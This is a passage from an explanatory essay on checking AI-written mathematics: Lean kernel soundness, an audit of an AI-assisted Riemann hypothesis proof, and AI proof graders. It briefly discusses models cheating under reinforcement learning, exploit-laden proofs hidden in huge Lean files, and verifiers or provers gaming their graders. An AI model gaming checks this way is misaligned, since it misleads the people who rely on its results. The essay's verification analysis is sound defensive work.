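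Proving a checker correct normally means proving that whenever it accepts a proof, the proof's conclusion follows by a written set of rules. Such a theorem would rule out a skipped check like the one in Lean's kernel, because a checker with that bug could accept something the rules don't allow. The theorem is useful only if the rules are the right ones, so someone has to compare them with Lean's logic, just as a reader has to compare a formal theorem with the original claim. This is difficult because the working definition of Lean's logic has largely been whatever the kernel accepts.

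The rules must also be consistent, since a perfect checker for contradictory rules would accept a proof of False. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so any argument that it is consistent has to assume something stronger. Mario Carneiro, who started lean4lean, modelled Lean's logic in set theory. His model assumes there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove they exist. If set theory with this assumption is consistent, so is Lean's logic.

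A correctness proof can also leave a gap between the program it describes and the program that runs. Con-leche depends on Lean's compiler to translate it correctly into machine code, and con-ron depends on the Rust compiler. For a checker outside Lean, someone must also establish that the mathematical description in the proof matches the source code. Candle, a checker that Kumar helped write for the proof assistant HOL Light, narrows this gap with a correctness proof that extends to the machine code.

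Even then, users still have to trust some parts of the system. *Type Checking in Lean 4* mentions the operating system and hardware that run the exporter and the checker. It also counts the kernel's special rules for whole numbers and text as part of the trusted logic. These rules let a checker add two large numbers directly instead of working through the definition of addition, and a mistake in them could make a false equation provable.

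Using one proof assistant to verify another is somewhat circular, since a fault in the first might cause it to accept a false proof that the second is correct. This is unlikely to happen to an honest author, who would have to trigger by accident an obscure fault that hides exactly the mistake the second checker contains. If an AI system writes the correctness proof, though, that proof needs the same audit as any other.

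### Critics of machine-checked proof, and a wager

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that formal checking can never settle whether a proof is right. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse. Their new paper responds to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with Lean proofs. They write that anyone who accepts those proofs has to trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the people who wrote the kernel. Using another program to check the proof checker only shifts the trust to that program.

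DeMillo and Lipton describe a danger they call "Single Point of Collapse". Mathematicians build on shared libraries, and if one false lemma entered a library unnoticed, any statement would become provable from it. DeMillo and Lipton think the volume of AI-written mathematics makes this more likely, because nobody will read most of it.

This criticism is partly right, since the July bug refutes the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page. But the list of things to trust is too long, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. DeMillo and Lipton also blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots", whereas de Moura's postmortem describes two unrelated faults. The mistake matters because a second checker wouldn't help against a shared blind spot, but in this case one that was a week newer would have caught the false proof.

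The collapse is possible but need not be permanent, because anyone can recheck an entire library after each repair, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. The current official kernel and nanoda both accept all of the Arena's version of Mathlib, so none of its proofs depends on the bugs repaired so far. Rechecking doesn't protect against undiscovered bugs or wrong definitions.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, draws a narrower conclusion from the Collatz episode. He acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, and that another may turn up tomorrow, but he thinks kernels like Lean's contain too much. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including the complicated nested ones. In Isabelle and HOL Light, code outside the kernel constructs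 such types from simpler ingredients and proves that they behave as intended. A bug in that code may make the construction fail, but it won't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

The disadvantage of a smaller kernel is that proofs get longer, because they have to spell out what a larger kernel does in one step. Lean keeps each proof as an object that other programs can check, so length matters. Breitner has started a project that may offer a compromise. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler ones after a proof is finished, so that a checker for a simpler logic could validate the result.

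Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether a false proof will deceive experts for long. The one who expects it to happen wins if all of these conditions are met within a year of the announcement:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that appears to settle a significant question, and it passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on the community's forum.
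- Nobody discovers for at least 48 hours that the proof is flawed, whether because of a subtly wrong statement or because of a bug in Lean.

The loser of the bet will pay a charity of the winner's choice. Kumar's proof would probably not have qualified, because the bettor who expects a successful deception concedes that anyone who reviewed it could tell it was cheating. That bettor argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, that companies have strong reasons to train on Lean, and that no software is ever completely secure.

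The other bettor writes and reviews Lean's proof-automation code, and also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but bets against a long deception because there are many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For instance, when someone writes out the bad declaration from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the declaration reaches the kernel. Investigators can also examine the exported file without running any of the prover's code. A short exploit in a short file is therefore easy to find, but the bettor worries about one buried in a very large proof, since a model can write 100 million lines, more than anyone can read.

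## A full audit of the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum also converges when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1, and there is exactly one way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1 so that it stays differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have real part ½.

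The positions of the zeta function's zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a smooth estimate. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that there are 78,498 primes up to one million and that the estimate is about 78,627. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the gap is less than √x · log x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. At one million, this limit is about 550.

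On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's AI model Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* puts the formal proof at 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days. Alpöge didn't release a written proof. The note gave the written proof's length as more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

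In the note, Alpöge also makes the unusual admission that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes. A referee could not have relied on him to explain every step and had no written proof to read, so the audit had to rest on the Lean code.

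Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof advertised as checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* lists them. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?* reports that Buzzard's first comment on the release was that people should see whether it compiled at all.

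Most of the answers came within two days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, certifies the proof by answering Buzzard's questions in turn. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of more detailed checks.

### Is the statement right?

Alpöge didn't write the statement, because Mathlib already had one:

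```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, then the real part of s is ½. The condition on n excludes the trivial zeros, such as s = −2, which would otherwise make the statement false. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where ζ has no value in ordinary mathematics but must have one in Lean. Mathlib's value there is about −0.98, which isn't zero, so the condition makes no difference, but including it means readers don't have to check the value.

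Most of the formal statement's meaning depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`. If Mathlib had defined it by the infinite sum alone, ζ(¼) would be 0, because Lean gives the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. Since ¼ is neither a trivial zero nor 1, anyone could then refute the formal statement in a few lines. Mathlib instead starts from an integral that works for every s, and the result is hard to recognise as Riemann's function. But the library contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its arbitrary value at 1, so a reader can accept the definition without studying the integral.

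*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this part of Mathlib. At that time, they had not tried to prove in Lean that their version of the hypothesis was equivalent to another formulation. The Lean and Mathlib communities base their approval on careful vetting by experts in Lean and number theory.

Sutherland added a different kind of evidence. HeadTopics reports that he used the theorem to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is especially useful when the other statement doesn't involve complex numbers. For example, Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of n add up to less than

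e^γ · n · log log n

for every whole number n above 5,040, where e^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the bound is about 39,878. (For 5,040 itself the sum is 19,344 and the bound about 19,237, so the inequality fails.) If someone derived Robin's inequality in Lean, a mistake in Mathlib's zeta function would no longer matter, because the inequality implies the hypothesis by Robin's own written proof.

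Alpöge's library also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like ζ(s) with repeating coefficients of a special kind, such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. This hypothesis must be read separately because it has different exceptions. With coefficients 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the function equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), and the first factor is zero at s = 2πi/log 2, which has real part 0. A formal version that excluded only the zeros at whole numbers would therefore be false. The usual version covers only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1.

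The communities' certification mentions only the ordinary hypothesis, so for the generalized one an outsider has to rely on Sutherland's log and a reading of the formal statement. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that the checks cover every Dirichlet L-function but no wider class. Many published theorems assume some form of the generalized hypothesis, and only some of them are now unconditional. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers needs only the Dirichlet version. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof that there are infinitely many primes p, like 7, for which the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats in blocks of p − 1 digits needs the hypothesis for a wider family, the Dedekind zeta functions. In a note, Alpöge says only that an extension of this sort should follow with more time.

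### Does the code compile?

Sutherland and Simon DeDeo, of Carnegie Mellon University, compiled the code within hours of its release, according to Geekweek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy* (2026). By the next day dozens of people had done the same, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they reproduced the same exported proof file.

Sutherland also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that his export, more than 61.5 billion bytes long, matched the original byte for byte. That is roughly 3,500 bytes per line of source code, which indicates how much detail Lean's elaborator fills in.

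The match let people divide up the later checks, because a result obtained on one copy of the file holds for every identical copy. The isolated rebuild also makes it unlikely that the proof depends on something the code downloaded or found on a particular computer.

### Does it prove exactly that statement?

A theorem in Alpöge's library could look like the Riemann hypothesis and mean something else, for instance if one of the 175,187 files gave a familiar name a new definition. To exclude this, community members wrote a challenge file that isolates the statement and imports only Mathlib. In outline, such a file needs just two lines:

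```
import Mathlib
theorem target : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

Nothing in Alpöge's library can affect the meaning of the challenge file. Two separately written tools, comparator and the comparison mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that the theorem in the library matches the one in the challenge file. *Гипотеза Римана* reports that the comparison succeeded for all five of the library's main theorems.

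The comparison also rules out assuming a missing step as a hypothesis, a trick used in the MIP\*=RE project, because the theorem would then no longer match the challenge. Sutherland checked the axioms separately and found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which excludes hidden placeholders and `native_decide`.

### Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Kumar's false proof of July had made this the hardest question to dismiss. The checks ran on the exported file, where no malicious program in the source files could interfere with them. These were the results by 22 November:

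| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | The whole export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | The whole export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | The whole export | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Each of the 175,187 modules | Accepted, five of them only after a second run |
| Lean's official kernel | Each of the 175,187 modules | Accepted |
| Lean's official kernel | The whole export | Still running in Sutherland's log |

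Xataka reports that nanoda ran on 80 threads, so its 28 minutes may represent up to 37 hours of processor time. The five modules that lean4lean did not accept at first had reached a limit on computation steps rather than being rejected, and all five passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Lean4lean's agreement is still weaker evidence than nanoda's, because lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug in July.

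The unfinished run matters because it checks the whole export from scratch, whereas checking modules one at a time assumes the results of earlier modules. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the log still listed some full replays as running at 16:10 UTC on 22 November. But a day earlier, the Lean and Mathlib communities had listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, so someone else's run had presumably finished.

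To the worry that Lean's logic might itself be inconsistent, the communities answer with the correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron. The full text of their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, describes these as proofs, relative to set theory, that the two programs cannot accept a false proof. (ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof too, but the statement names only the other two.)

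Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of a problem was "approximately zero". Understanding AI argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is less reassuring if a prover has searched for such bugs, and 17 million lines leave plenty of room to hide an exploit.

Even so, a real proof is far more likely than an exploit, which would need a usable fault in every one of these programs. For con-leche and con-ron, the fault would have to lie outside what their correctness proofs cover, such as in a compiler or in set theory itself. The exploit would also have to work in programs that different people wrote in different languages, and its only apparent purpose would be to prove something most number theorists already believed.

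Later checks support this. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the verification and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. By 29 November several teams had checked the proof, and Datta reports that one of them had cut it to about 76,000 lines and judged it correct. An exploit would be much harder to hide in the shorter proof.

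### Credit, understanding and the prize

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not who thought of each step. The main account of this is Alpöge's note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem, after which Claude went far ahead. For example, when the argument had to handle a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

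According to the note's timeline, as reported by HeadTopics, work began in earnest on 6 October, the decisive combination of methods came on 15 November, and the proof of the generalized hypothesis followed a day later. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the announcement did not identify the version of Claude, and menow.fr adds that the documents give no procedure that the public could repeat. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the same approach would succeed on other problems.

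The certification doesn't explain the proof either. Andrew Granville, of the University of Montreal, called Alpöge's note unclear, according to Geekweek. Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, considers the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. The communities say they look forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas, and Rubinstein has already posted a draft exposition.

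De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument is a proof only if people can share it, follow it and learn from it. By that definition, Alpöge's library isn't yet a proof. Their objection continues the dispute over the four-colour theorem about what "proof" should mean, and it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. It does identify a limit of the audit, which was never designed to test whether anyone has learned from the argument. All four of Buzzard's questions can have satisfactory answers even if nobody has.

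The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but it will consider an award only after the solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. On 22 November its website still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved", according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Alpöge's release consists of a note and code on a personal website. Unless the institute counts that as publication, the two years haven't started, and it can't award the prize before December 2028.

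## Judging proofs written in ordinary language

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as Lean code without a written proof. Most of the hundreds of results OpenAI had released six weeks earlier have a written proof but no formal one. An expert, an AI grader or both must read such a proof to check it.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on The New York Times, counts 377 results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports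 that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. That is about 156 of the 372 families, close to the 162 manuscripts with Lean proofs that DeMillo and Lipton mention.

McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading every Lean proof in the release and confirming that they were consistent, without claiming to understand any of them. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statements are faithful to the informal ones. The other 58% of the main results have only proofs written in ordinary language.

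OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised fourteen others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae later credited outside experts. These corrections don't give an error rate, because hardly anyone had yet had time to read the other 705 manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, who later audited the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean versions.

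### How experts grade a proof

At an olympiad, graders usually work from a marking scheme, which sets out how many of a problem's seven points each part of a solution earns. Experienced judges also marked the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs of problems from 20 competitions, published by the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT. When two judges marked the same proof independently, they agreed about 90% of the time. This rate is a useful benchmark for AI graders, since no grader can be expected to agree with the experts much more often than the experts agree with each other.

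Research problems have no marking scheme, and often only a few people know the area well enough to grade a proof. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave AI developers a week to solve ten questions from mathematicians' current research. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that expert reviewers accepted about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model. Assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, five unanimously and one by majority. Experts who agree on every line of a proof can still disagree about whether an omitted step is routine or the real difficulty.

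Judging these proofs mainly takes expert time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. At a week per manuscript, which would be quick for a research paper, one specialist would need about 15 years to check all 722. Nine mathematicians worked on checking and explaining one earlier result, the counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in number theory, found seven relevant, and noted that only one had a Lean proof.

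Bad writing also makes proofs harder to grade. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Experts won't grade a proof they are unwilling to read, though bad writing isn't evidence that the theorem is false.

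Sometimes outsiders can't judge a proof because they aren't allowed to read it. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page text until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. For now, everyone else has to rely on the committee's opinion.

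Peer-reviewed papers by humans can contain errors too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal, which people translated into Lean and AI models then audited. In seven of the papers, the models found a missing assumption without which the theorem is false. Most of these assumptions were trivial, and an expert reader would probably supply them without noticing. Doing so is reasonable when the author knew about the assumption and left it out as obvious. It is riskier with a learned system, which may have left the assumption out because its argument never dealt with the case where the assumption fails.

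### Scoring against a rubric

A learned grader is a model that reads a proof and returns a verdict, a score or a list of faults. Early graders were poor. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark AI solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Most models earned less than 5% of the points, and models that graded the same solutions scored them far too high. Those figures are now out of date. By July 2025 an OpenAI model had earned 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

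One way to improve an AI grader is to give it the reference solution and marking scheme that a human grader would have. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had experts score 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. Their best grader gave a strong model both aids and combined its scores from several runs. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. When graders picked the best of 16 proofs for each problem, the chosen proofs averaged 2.48 points for a simple right-or-wrong grader, 4.14 for a grader with a marking scheme, and 4.62 for the experts.

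Rubrics work best when somebody has already solved the problem. An open problem has no reference solution, and a rubric written around one method may give no credit to a valid proof that uses another.

### Finding the first wrong step

A stricter test asks the grader where a proof goes wrong. Here is a short proof that if n² is even, then n is even:

1. Suppose n² is even.
2. Then n is divisible by 4.
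3. So n is even.

The theorem is true, but step 2 doesn't follow, since n = 2 is a counterexample. A grader asked to locate the first error should answer "2" for this proof and "correct" for a valid one.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on AI-written proofs for 350 olympiad problems, with the first wrong step in each flawed proof marked by experts. GPT-5.4, reading each proof once, correctly judged whether it was valid in 88% of cases, but its full answer, including the location of any error, was right in only 72%. In 16% of cases, it correctly rejected the proof but identified the wrong step.

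### A second model that checks the criticism

Training can make this problem worse if a grader's reward depends only on how close its score is to an expert's. If the expert gave a proof 0, the grader earns full reward for a score of 0, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a grader, which they call a verifier, to critique a proof and then score it. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, ½ for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. If an expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the basic reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. With this reward alone, the verifier could earn 1 by correctly scoring a flawed proof 0 while inventing the fault. A second model, the meta-verifier, therefore reads the critique and rates whether the faults are real and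 whether they justify the score. The basic reward is multiplied by this rating, so the verifier earns nothing if its critique is rated 0.

With this change, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from this kind of model.

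DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. As those proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek replaced new expert labels with repeated AI grading. The verifier checked each proof many times, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on each reported fault. A proof received a low score only if enough critiques passed the vote, and the top score if no run found a real fault. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

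OSVerify, a more recent system, divides the work of checking research papers in a similar way. One agent suggests possible errors and another tries to confirm them. Liu, who helped build a family of such systems, reports that OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it checked. It also found an error in a number theory paper on the Manin constant after 12 rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had found nothing. In that case OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, so the arrangement of the agents probably mattered more than the strength of the model. The 11 preprints are a small sample, and a mistake in a preprint doesn't necessarily invalidate its theorem. In October OpenAI corrected 14 manuscripts and withdrew only three.

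### Splitting a proof into claims that Lean can check

A proof assistant can help check a written proof that nobody has fully formalized, but it has to check the right claims. If someone uses Lean to check the short proof above by testing whether "n² is even" implies "n is even", a prover will find its own proof, and the mistake in step 2 will go unnoticed.

Wang and colleagues designed FaithSieve to avoid this. It works as follows:

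1. A language model breaks each step into smaller ones, without repairing anything.
2. It records what the proof has established before and after each small step, and what remains to be shown.
3. It rates how suspicious each inference looks, from 0 to 1. The system selects the earliest one above 0.6, along with a few that come before it.
4. It writes each selected inference as an explicit claim, such as "if n² is even, then n is divisible by 4", and translates the claim into Lean.
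5. If the inference looks sound, a prover tries to prove the claim. If it looks wrong, the prover tries to prove the opposite or find a counterexample.

In the example, n = 2 refutes the claim, so the system reports an error in step 2. If the prover runs out of time, the result counts as inconclusive, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false.

Unfaithful translation could spoil all this. Suppose the model writes "if n² is divisible by 16, then n is divisible by 4" in Lean. This is true, and a proof of it would seem to support the faulty step. Before running the prover, FaithSieve therefore gives each translation a score,

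S = √(P · C) · H,

where P measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, C how well it preserves the conclusion, and H how well it preserves the meaning as a whole, including the direction of the implication. To illustrate with invented ratings, the translation above keeps the assumption that n is a whole number but replaces the one about n², so P might be ½. With C = 1 and H = 0.6, S is about 0.42. The system revises translations that score too low, and ignores the Lean result if revision doesn't help. A language model supplies the ratings, so the filter can make mistakes too.

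These are the results for GPT-5.4 on the 350 olympiad proofs:

| Method | Right about whether the proof is valid | Also right about the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 88.3% | 72.3% |
| FaithSieve | 93.7% | 81.4% |
| FaithSieve with a looser faithfulness filter | 86.3% | 70.9% |
| FaithSieve without splitting the steps | 72.3% | 60.9% |

With the looser filter, the system did slightly worse than a single reading without Lean. On 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve gave the right answer, including the step, 84.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a single reading. It also raised the score of a much smaller model on the olympiad proofs from 53.7% to 74%, just above GPT-5.4's score without help.

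GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote all the proofs in these tests, and the problems came from olympiads and standard university subjects. Research proofs by a 2026 model may contain subtler mistakes and use objects that Mathlib doesn't define. Even within the university set, the score was 100% in linear algebra and 60% in convex analysis, though the convex analysis score is based on only 30 proofs.

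### How much an accepted proof is worth

A grader's accuracy doesn't show how likely an accepted proof is to be correct. That also depends on what share of the submitted proofs are correct. As an illustration, suppose that 20% of proofs are correct, and that a grader accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts 190 of the 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is then

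190 / (190 + 80) ≈ 70%.

If only 2% of the proofs were correct, as might happen with very hard problems, the same grader would accept 19 correct proofs and 98 wrong ones, so only 16% of the accepted proofs would be correct. To make this calculation for the October release, an outsider needs to know how often the model fails. Infobae reports that Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which would help.

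Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a wrong proof is accepted. Suppose that a system makes ten wrong attempts at a proof, and that the same grader judges each one independently, with a 90% chance of rejecting it. The chance that the grader rejects all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one passes about 65% of the time. With 20 attempts, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 88%. If the system also reads the grader's criticisms and revises its proof until they stop, a wrong proof may be even more likely to pass, because the system can learn what the grader misses.

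Running the grader more often helps less than the number of readings suggests, because the same model does every reading and may repeat its mistakes. In its most thorough search, DeepSeekMath-V2 stops early only when a proof passes all 64 readings by the verifier. If each reading had an independent 10% chance of missing a given error, the chance of all 64 missing it would be 10⁻⁶⁴. But if the model misunderstands a step in the same way every time, 64 readings are little more likely to catch the error than one.

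Putting a prover and a grader in a loop can still improve proofs. Liu reports that on one problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, which alternates between writing and checking with GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. But the final check should come from an expert or a grader whose feedback the system has never used, not from the grader in the loop.

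### Errors in an unfamiliar argument

Human referees look hardest where they expect errors, and they learn where to expect them from other people's mistakes. Trained graders learn this in much the same way, from proofs and corrections written by people or by models trained on human writing. If a system makes a new kind of mistake in a new kind of argument, both the referee and the grader may have no reason to look closely at it. A grader built on the same model as the prover has a further weakness, because it may tend to accept the same wrong steps that the prover tends to write.

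Researchers could test directly whether graders miss more errors in unfamiliar arguments by planting the same errors in familiar and unfamiliar ones. The evidence so far is less direct. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and compared their steps with those in Mathlib. OpenAI's mix of steps differed from Mathlib's 5.8 times as much as a random sample of Mathlib's proofs differs from the rest. Excluding the output of automated tactics reduced this to between 3.4 and 3.9 times. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, which the comparison doesn't control for.

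Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Human authors usually state a lemma because the argument needs it, so referees use lemmas to find the difficult parts of a proof. If the written proofs also contain unnecessary lemmas, this method is unreliable. They may not, since formal and written proofs of the same theorem can differ considerably.

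The Manin constant paper shows that several strong models can repeatedly miss the same error, but not that they missed it because the argument was unusual. Graders can also reject correct proofs. The mathematician writing for ACS asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Without an expert's verdict, nobody can tell whether the model found a real error or objected only because the argument was unfamiliar.

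People can check unfamiliar arguments. The unit-distance counterexample applied algebraic number theory to a problem about points in the plane, and the nine mathematicians who examined it confirmed and explained it. But they had only one argument to study, and the October release contains hundreds.

### When formalization is worth its cost

Formal proofs used to take years, but AI systems have made them much faster to produce. By the times given in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, formally checking OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof added only about a fifth to the time the agents had spent finding it. By 2 October 2026 a prover from the company Axiom Math had formalized the proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. No other system had formalized any of the remaining ten, so the effort required still varies a great deal from one theorem to the next.

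Whether to formalize a proof depends mostly on who will rely on the result. Suppose that an accepted proof has a 30% chance of being wrong, as in the first illustration, and that a mathematician plans to spend six months building on it. The expected loss is nearly two months of work, which easily justifies spending a day or so of machine time on formalization. The case is stronger if other papers depend on the result, as shown by the sign error that invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts. Formalization is also worth trying when no expert can follow the argument, or when the system submitted many attempts to a grader before one passed.

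A proof may not be worth formalizing if it is a two-page argument that a specialist can read in an afternoon, or a counterexample that anyone can test by calculation. When Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, someone has to write them and others have to check them, which can take longer than refereeing the paper. In that case it makes sense to formalize only the steps that experts or AI graders find doubtful.

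An attempt at formalization can be useful even when it fails. In November 2026 Alessandro Masullo announced a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. A referee who found one of these might have asked only for a correction. The Lean project showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis, so correcting the other errors would not have made the proof valid.

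Some systems avoid grading written proofs by searching for a formal proof from the start, an approach that *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) tested on open problems. After the October withdrawals, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suggested an easier precaution for results that already exist as text. He said OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

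## Whether a model's account of its reasoning can be trusted

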